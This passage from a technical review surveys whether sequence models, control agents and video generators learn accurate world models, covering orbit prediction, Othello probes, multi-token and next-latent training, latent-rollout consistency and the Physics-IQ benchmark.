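The table shows that the transformer's predictions follow no stable simple law. It doesn't show that the transformer contains five laws of gravity, because symbolic regression returns a formula even when no simple rule fits. The method can find the right answer, since it recovered Newton's law every time from a simple predictor with access to the true state.

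It may be impossible to infer a small planet's mass from its positions, because the mass barely affects the orbit. The researchers therefore included two known forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. Within a system, only the distance then varied. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its predicted forces did not follow Newton's law either.

### Scores on lattices and Othello

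The other tests used the five-position strip and Othello. Vafa and colleagues compared transformers with four recurrent designs: a basic recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, which has a gated memory, and two newer models called Mamba and Mamba-2. After training on next tokens, every model's top prediction was legal at least 99% of the time in both worlds. Their scores on the inductive bias probe were much lower:

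| | Strip: respects state | Strip: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The transformer scored lowest on the strip, perhaps because it has less need than a recurrent network to carry its state forward. In Othello, pretraining made the transformer worse at distinguishing boards and barely changed its score for respecting state.

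Despite these scores, pretraining did help the models with some tasks about the board. When fine-tuned to report which colour had more discs, for example, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Models with better probe scores tended to do better on these tasks, although the correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.48 to 0.96.

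The difference may come partly from the tasks. The inductive bias probe assigns each board an independent random label, so two boards that differ by one disc often have opposite labels. A network that represented every square perfectly might still treat those boards alike, because networks tend to learn smooth functions of their features. Such a representation is much better suited to counting discs. The Othello scores also come from a narrow set of positions, since all 210 test openings were reorderings of the same ten moves.

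### Boards that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to group states with the same legal next moves. To test for this next-token coarsening, they fine-tuned pretrained models to output the whole Othello board. Many of the predicted boards had errors but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The models often recovered only enough of the board to determine the legal next moves.

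The researchers also split the score for distinguishing states into one for pairs of states with the same legal moves and one for pairs with different legal moves. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different ones. On the strip, it scored 0.63 and 0.71. All the other models also scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves.

Similarity between states could explain some of this gap. On the strip, positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same moves and are 1.3 steps apart on average, while pairs of positions with different legal moves average 2.3 steps apart. A model that only confused neighbouring positions would show a gap in the same direction. In Othello, boards that allow the same moves may also have more discs in common. The incorrectly drawn boards are more direct evidence of coarsening.

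A test based on legal moves can miss these errors because a wrong board can allow the right moves. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of 10 million games, instead scores whether a model reconstructs the exact position throughout a game.

### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit experiment failed because of how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. At the start of training, the embeddings of neighbouring bins were no more similar than those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system, so the transformer had to learn from data which bins were close together.

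The released model learned the coordinates only roughly. Liu and colleagues found that a linear map could recover them from the token embeddings with an R² of about 0.86. In this learned map, a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clusters. Without precise positions for two bodies, a model will also have trouble computing the distance between them, which gravity depends on.

Experiments with simple sine waves showed how the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D affect the map:

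1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, learning an equally good map with twice as many bins requires about 2.2 times as much data. In tests at larger scales, extra data helped less than the formula predicts, while using fewer bins greatly improved the map.

Giving the model coordinates as continuous numbers avoids the problem, but small errors build up as the model predicts from its own output, and the predicted planet may fall into the sun or fly away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the model learned to predict well despite such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than tokens at every dataset size they tested. Without noise, tokens could be more accurate when there was plenty of data, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues chose them.

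The new transformers still did not learn Newtonian mechanics when they could see 100 past positions. They represented the shape of the orbit, as in Kepler's description of planets moving along ellipses. To obtain a representation of force, the researchers had to limit the transformer to the two most recent positions. The table gives the approximate R² of linear probes:

| Past positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
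|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

With a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A body that has moved from 10 to 12 would coast to 14, but an acceleration of −0.5 over one unit of time brings it to 13.5. The transformer cannot fit an ellipse directly from only two positions, so it needs the acceleration. When it has 100 positions, it can fit the ellipse and continue along it. Fitting the ellipse also gave more accurate long-range predictions because using many points averages out the noise, so the training objective favoured this method whenever the context was long enough.

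In their reply, Liu and colleagues explain much of the original failure but concede the central finding that a model can predict orbits accurately without representing the forces behind them, even with better inputs. They also acknowledge that they used only linear probes, which show that force is decodable but not that the transformer would use it to learn a new task.

Their orbits were simpler too. The sun's gravity was the same in every system, so a planet's acceleration depended only on its position. In the original data the sun's mass varied, and two positions would not be enough to determine that mass.

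### Why decodable states may not guide learning

These results don't necessarily conflict with the belief-state experiments, in which small transformers kept distinctions that the next token didn't require. Those experiments tested only whether the beliefs could be decoded. When a model is fine-tuned on 100 examples, many features fit the data, and the easier ones may dominate.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, found a similar contrast in a transformer trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. A linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection with 93% accuracy. The team also took pairs of routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination, so any continuation of one was also valid for the other. The model accepted only 11% of the continuations it had generated for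 one route when they followed the other. Although a probe could usually identify the taxi's location, the model's predictions still depended heavily on how the taxi had got there.

The 11% figure depends on defining "accept" as assigning a probability above 1%. The model was trained on shortest paths, so it might represent a turn as legal but give it a low probability because shortest paths rarely include it. Balogh and Jelasity criticise measures of this type for relying on an arbitrary threshold, and designed their chess attacks to avoid one.

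### Predicting further ahead

If next-token training lets a model merge different states, training it to predict several tokens ahead might keep them separate, as predicting further ahead does for an ideal observer of the five-position strip. Multi-token prediction adds layers that predict several future tokens from the current hidden state. These layers are removed after training, and the model generates text one token at a time as usual.

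Zhong and colleagues show that this can also merge states that should stay separate. They trained a small linear model on two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E. When the model had to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened the connection from A to D, which never occurred in the data. Because C and D both lead to E, learning to reach E from A strengthened A's connections to both. Training can therefore merge states that share only one future token.

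On random graphs, training transformers to predict four tokens instead of one raised the average probability of such an illegal shortcut from 0.0027% to 0.0104%. To reduce this effect, Zhong and colleagues added a loss that compares each multi-step prediction with the hidden state the model reaches after reading the true intermediate tokens. A further loss pulls the prediction towards the embedding of the correct token. Together these reduced the shortcut probability to 0.0063%. On the Manhattan routes, the results were:

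| | One token | Eight tokens | Eight tokens, with added losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Valid routes after random detours | 69.2% | 71.6% | 73.3% |
| Continuations accepted from another route to the same state | 10.8% | 11.4% | 14.3% |
| Predicted differences between states that match the map | 35.7% | 29.3% | 28.5% |

The new targets made the model more consistent about routes that reach the same state, but less accurate about how states differ. Even the best version accepted only 14% of equivalent continuations.

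Next-latent prediction makes the hidden state itself a target. Teoh and colleagues train a small network to predict the transformer's next hidden state from its current one and the next token. The total loss is

L = next-token loss + λ₁ × error in the predicted hidden state + λ₂ × KL

where KL measures how far the next-token probabilities from the predicted hidden state differ from those of the true one. The error in the hidden state also trains the transformer itself, and a stop-gradient on the target helps prevent collapse.

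The researchers tested this on random walks through Manhattan, a map with 4,580 intersections. All their models chose legal turns 100% of the time on familiar types of route. The other measures differed:

| | Next token | Multi-token | Next latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes between new pairs of places | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Valid routes after random detours | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Same continuation from two routes to the same state | 65% | 64% | 71% |
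| Effective dimensions of the hidden states | 160 | 58 | 53 |

Next-latent prediction gave the most compact and consistent states, but multi-token prediction performed equally well on detours. Next-latent prediction's advantage was larger in Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines numbers to reach a target. Predicting one step ahead in latent space raised accuracy from 33% to 55%, compared with 39% for the corresponding multi-token model. When both methods predicted eight steps ahead, their accuracies were nearly equal, at 59% and 57%.

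Training data may matter more for robustness than these changes in target. Teoh and colleagues' next-token model, trained on random walks, completed 85% of routes even when random turns replaced its choice 75% of the time. Zhong and colleagues' next-token model, trained on shortest paths, completed only 69%, even though each step had just a 1% chance of a detour. Random walks visit many situations that shortest paths avoid, but the models also differed in other ways.

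Changing the training target doesn't always help. Balogh and Jelasity trained some of their chess models to predict every legal move equally instead of the move played. For models trained on 10 million random games, this raised the share of games with an illegal move from 17% to 90% when the model played both sides. Training the model to report the board as well as predict the next token made little difference, and 19% of games had an illegal move.

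The benefits of next-latent training for ordinary language are also small so far. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The best next-latent model averaged 59.2% on a set of multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 58.8% for next-token training, and was slightly worse at predicting the next token.

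## What control and video models keep of motion and physics

Othello-GPT and the orbit predictors took moves or coordinates as input, but control agents and video models usually have to infer motion from a series of images. An agent can earn a high reward, and a video model can produce realistic output, without representing that motion accurately.

### Faithful world models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider define a standard for latent world models that doesn't depend on reward. A model is faithful if, once it has enough context, it meets two conditions:

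1. Predicting the next latent state gives the same result as encoding what actually happens next: dynamics(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}.
2. Different true states never share a latent state.

Suppose a ball moves 4 pixels per frame and the encoder outputs its position and velocity. When the ball is at pixel 10, the latent state is (10, 4). A faithful dynamics model predicts (14, 4), which is also what the encoder outputs one frame later. A prediction of (13, 4) breaks the first condition. An encoder that outputs (0, 0) for every scene can meet the first condition but breaks the second.

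A model can fail this standard and still suit its task. The robot rewarded for being at the dock could treat the red and blue rooms as one without losing reward, but its model would not be faithful.

Latent rollout consistency (LRC) measures the first condition. The researchers encode the start of an episode, run the dynamics model for H steps with the recorded actions and no further observations, and compare the predicted latent state ẑ_H with the one the encoder produces from the real observations:

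LRC(H) = 1 − (mean squared error of ẑ_H) / (variance of z_H)

If the variance is 4 and the squared error is 1, LRC is 75%. A score of 0 means the predictions are no better than always predicting the average latent state.

A collapsed encoder makes latent states easy to predict, so a high LRC means little unless probes can also read the true state. Probes alone can miss errors in the dynamics. In one simulation, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner the exact state but added noise to its forecasts. Probes still read the state perfectly, but LRC and reward both fell. With noise only in the encoder, LRC fell sharply even though the dynamics were exact, and reward could stay high. A low LRC therefore does not show whether the encoder or the dynamics is at fault.

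### High reward with poor rollouts

The researchers tested DreamerV3, which reconstructs images and predicts reward; TD-MPC2, which predicts latent states, reward and value; and LeWorldModel, which predicts only latent states. The tasks were Pendulum (swinging a pole upright), CartPole (swinging a pole upright by moving a cart) and Reacher (touching a target with a two-link arm). For each task, they trained one version of each model on images and another on the true physical state, including velocities.

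Nonlinear probes read positions with errors of 0–7% in most cases, where 100% is the error of a control probe trained on shuffled answers. Image-trained models did almost as well as state-trained ones. Velocity errors were 3–22%, and image-trained models did much worse than state-trained ones. In CartPole, errors were largest when the cart or pole moved fast.

The image-trained versions of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their rollouts were poor. In CartPole, image-based predictions from all three models drifted from the real motion within 30 steps. At 0.02 seconds per step, that is 0.6 seconds of simulated time, although one passage in the paper gives 0.3.

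TD-MPC2 can work despite this because it plans only three steps ahead and uses its value function to estimate the value of what follows. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the reward, value and policy networks and planned with the frozen dynamics alone, the state-trained models still scored about 900 out of 1,000 on Pendulum and CartPole, given a long enough planning horizon. The image-trained models reached only about 550 and 400. Their value and policy networks had therefore been compensating for inaccurate dynamics. Reacher needed only one step of lookahead, so both versions solved it.

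The same mismatch appeared in a TD-MPC2 model with 317 million parameters trained on 30 tasks. The rank correlation between reward and LRC at 30 steps was −0.11, which is not significant. On most walking tasks, the model earned nearly the maximum reward even though its LRC was close to zero. LRC tended to be lower on tasks with more state variables (a correlation of −0.53). This model received true states, so images are not the only cause of poor rollouts.

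One objection to the main tests is that they used random actions, which took the agents into unfamiliar situations. Repeating the tests on each agent's own behaviour gave the same or lower LRC in every case except image-trained LeWorldModel on Reacher.

LeWorldModel showed the opposite mismatch. Its image-trained version had an LRC of 96.7% at 10 steps in CartPole but scored only 151, compared with 757 for the state-trained version. It had no value function, and swinging up the pole takes longer than 30 steps. Scores also depend on the planner. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, found that judging a plan only by its final predicted state can make models of this type look worse than they are. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider avoided that problem by scoring every predicted state in a plan.

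In CartPole, the state-trained LeWorldModel had an LRC of 99.9% at 30 steps and a velocity error below 1%. Their conclusion that none of the models solves its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully is therefore too strong for this model, though it fits the image-trained models better.

### Missing velocity and scrambled states

An image-trained model could predict badly because it lacks information about velocity, or because it encodes that information in a form that is hard to use. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested both possibilities in CartPole.

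To test for missing information, they trained new models whose encoders received the true velocities along with the images. During a rollout, a model received the velocities only at the start and had to predict the rest. They also trained versions of TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on one image at a time instead of three. The table gives LRC at 10 steps, followed by the velocity error:

| Input | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
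|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 95.2%, 2.3% | 97.4%, 1.2% | 100.0%, 0.7% |
| Images | 63.8%, 9.5% | 29.6%, 11.5% | 96.7%, 10.2% |
| Images and velocity | 37.9%, 8.1% | 80.8%, 1.9% | 99.6%, 1.3% |
| One image | – | 27.7%, 130.6% | 79.4%, 130.4% |
| One image and velocity | – | 79.5%, 1.8% | 99.3%, 1.3% |

With one image, probes could not recover velocity at all. Supplying velocity greatly improved TD-MPC2's rollouts, but the model still did worse than with the true state, so missing velocity was only part of the problem. With one image and velocity, TD-MPC2's LRC fell from 79.5% at 10 steps to 5.0% at 30, yet it earned a reward of 865.

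DreamerV3 did not benefit from the extra velocity input. Its velocity error barely changed, so its latent state may never have captured the input properly. One possible reason is that the velocity reached the encoder but not the part of the model that forecasts from memory.

To test for information in an awkward form, the researchers replaced the images with a scrambled version of CartPole's five state variables. The scrambling was invertible, so it lost no information. For example, a scrambling could replace a position of 1 and a velocity of 3 with their sum, 4, and their difference, −2, then multiply any negative number by 0.2 to get 4 and −0.4. Someone who knows the steps can reverse them to recover 1 and 3, but a model has to learn to do so.

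LeWorldModel solved the task with the original state and with one layer of scrambling, which only adds and subtracts multiples of the variables. With two or three layers, which include nonlinear steps like the multiplication above, its rollouts deteriorated and it failed. The probe error for position rose from about 0.5% with one layer to more than 1.5% with two. Missing information can't explain these failures, which resemble the trouble orbit predictors had when each coordinate arrived as an arbitrary token.

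Both interventions used only CartPole, and all three main tasks are simple and deterministic. These dynamics models produced much better rollouts from true states, so they can learn simple motion when given suitable variables. The results show that good control does not require an accurate model, but they do not establish how often larger systems fail in the same way.

### Colour before shape in video generators

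In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on up to 3 million simulated videos of balls that moved steadily, collided or fell. The models received the first three frames, which are enough to determine velocity, and generated the rest.

For steady motion within the range of the training data, the largest model trained on the most data had an average velocity error of 0.012, compared with 0.010 for the true videos measured the same way. For speeds and sizes outside that range, its error was 0.427, and neither more data nor a larger model reliably reduced it.

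The errors suggested that the models were imitating similar training videos. Models trained only on slow and fast balls tended to slow down or speed up a ball of intermediate speed until it resembled a training example. Other models, trained on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction.

Kang and colleagues tested which attributes most determine what a video model treats as similar. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it the opening frames of a red square. The model could keep the colour and turn the square into a ball, or keep the shape and turn it blue. In all 1,400 such tests, it kept the colour and changed the shape. After training on small red balls and large blue ones, a model kept the colour and changed the size in all 202 tests. Comparisons of the remaining pairs showed that the order of priority was colour, size,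 velocity, then shape.

Pixel error could explain part of this order. A ball covers about 79% of a square of the same width, so turning one into the other changes about a fifth of the square's pixels, while recolouring the square changes them all. Pixel error doesn't explain as well why velocity ranks below colour, because a ball in the wrong place causes errors both where it is and where it should be. Simplicity bias could explain that, as in the earlier example of red and fast balls. The exact order could depend on the test values, since the comparisons of size and velocity used only two extremes of each.

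More varied training data helped with new combinations of familiar objects. In a more complex simulator, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object. When the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of videos of unseen combinations that were physically implausible fell from 67% to 10%. The number of videos also rose tenfold, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. A smaller model trained on all 60 combinations still produced implausible videos 24% of the time.

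### Motion inside video encoders

Kang and colleagues inferred what their models had learned from generated videos. With a video encoder, researchers can probe the latent states directly. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) used linear probes to test whether four encoders represent which way time runs in a clip, how fast things move and in which direction:

| Encoder | What it learns from | Direction of time | Speed | Direction of motion |
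|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | Matching images with text | 65.3 | 73.5 | 97.4 |
| ViCLIP | Matching videos with text | 56.9 | 70.3 | 97.5 |
| VideoMAE | Reconstructing hidden pixels | 65.1 | 76.8 | 95.7 |
| V-JEPA | Predicting hidden latent states | 80.8 | 81.2 | 98.8 |

V-JEPA did best on time and speed. The high scores for direction of motion are misleading, because an object's starting position was enough to give the answer in these clips, and even SigLIP, an image encoder, scored 97.4. Training on video did not guarantee a better representation of speed, since ViCLIP, a video model, scored below SigLIP.

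Violation-of-expectation tests compare a model's surprise at impossible events, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, with its surprise at possible ones. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, found that V-JEPA can distinguish such events in synthetic and real videos without being trained for the task, though its performance varied across conditions. They credit this ability mainly to predicting in a learned latent space.

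Joseph and colleagues found that pixel reconstruction, like latent prediction, can produce representations that separate possible from impossible videos. They trained linear probes on V-JEPA 2, which predicts latent representations, and VideoMAE-v2, which reconstructs pixels. In V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy jumped from about 50% (chance) to 85–95% around a third of the way through the layers. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar change, but smaller versions did not reliably. The models differ in size and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

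Probe accuracy was highest in the middle layers and declined towards the output. The small transformers trained on hidden-state processes also lost information in their final layer.

The probes could also decode acceleration from early layers, before velocity was fully decodable. A physics engine would normally compute velocity first and derive acceleration from its changes. The encoders seem to estimate acceleration directly from local patterns in the video instead.

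To find out how the encoders process motion, the team blocked attention between nearby parts of the video in the layers where direction becomes readable:

| Attention blocked | Direction of motion (R²) | Possible or impossible | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Nearby in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Nearby in space and time | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Local attention therefore matters much more for motion than for recognising still images. Blocking attention across time reduced judgments of possibility almost to chance, but the direction of motion stayed fairly readable. This fits the earlier finding that the encoders barely reuse direction for those judgments. The tests covered simple motion in two families of encoder, and diffusion generators may represent physics differently.

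### Realistic video and accurate physics

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, built the Physics-IQ benchmark to compare generated videos with real experiments. They filmed 66 scenarios, such as falling dominoes and liquids being poured, twice each from three angles. A video model receives the last frame of a three-second opening, or several frames if it accepts them, usually with a text description. It then generates the next five seconds.

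Three of the benchmark's four measures compare where and when movement occurs in the real and generated videos. The simplest divides the area where both videos contain movement by the area where either does. If 100 pixels change in the real video, 80 change in the generated one and 60 change in both, the score is 60 / (100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5. The fourth measure is the squared pixel error. The combined score is 100 when a generated video matches the real one as closely as a second take of the same experiment does.

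The best of eight generators scored 29.5 for physical accuracy. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. A multimodal language model asked to pick out the generated video from a real and generated pair was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to guessing, but 86.9% for one version of Google's Lumiere. Realism and physical accuracy were not significantly correlated across the generators. With only eight of them, a correlation would have needed to exceed about 0.7 to be significant, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

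In a test where a burning match approached a glass of water, Runway Gen 3 generated a candle from nowhere, which the match then lit. Each frame looked realistic, but the sequence was impossible. In an early trial, Lumiere turned a red pool table green, probably because green tables are more common. A strong regularity in the training data can override colour, even though colour may have had the highest priority in Kang and colleagues' simulations.

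Some of the low scores came from the benchmark itself. Sora often cut to a different camera angle, which the measures penalised heavily. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59. They rewrote the prompts, removed the irrelevant movement from the reference videos and gave every video equal weight. They then tested six newer generators:

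| Generator | Original benchmark | Verified benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

All six remained far below the ceiling of 100, but the ranking changed considerably. Better prompts doubled Sora 2's score on the original measures, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement. With the original prompts, Sora 2 scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025 but 12.7 in April 2026, so a product's score can also change substantially after release.

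These generators received only one frame, so they depended on the prompt for information about speed. In one scenario, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. The original prompt didn't indicate the ball's speed, and HunyuanVideo made the ball stop. Failing that version was not clear evidence of poor physics, because the prompt left the outcome open. The revised prompt specifies that the ball hits the duck. In Motamed and colleagues' tests, the versions of VideoPoet and Lumiere that received several frames scored higher than the single-frame versions (29.5 against 20.3 for VideoPoet and 23.0 against 19.0 for Lumiere).

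Rädsch and colleagues report that the highest score on the original benchmark had reached 62.6 by June 2026, more than twice the best score in the first tests. A method that uses a latent world model to improve a video generator's physics during generation achieved this score. Even a much higher score would not prove that a generator follows physical laws, because the benchmark measures movement and pixels, not whether energy or momentum is conserved. The benchmark can also penalise a plausible outcome that differs from the filmed one.
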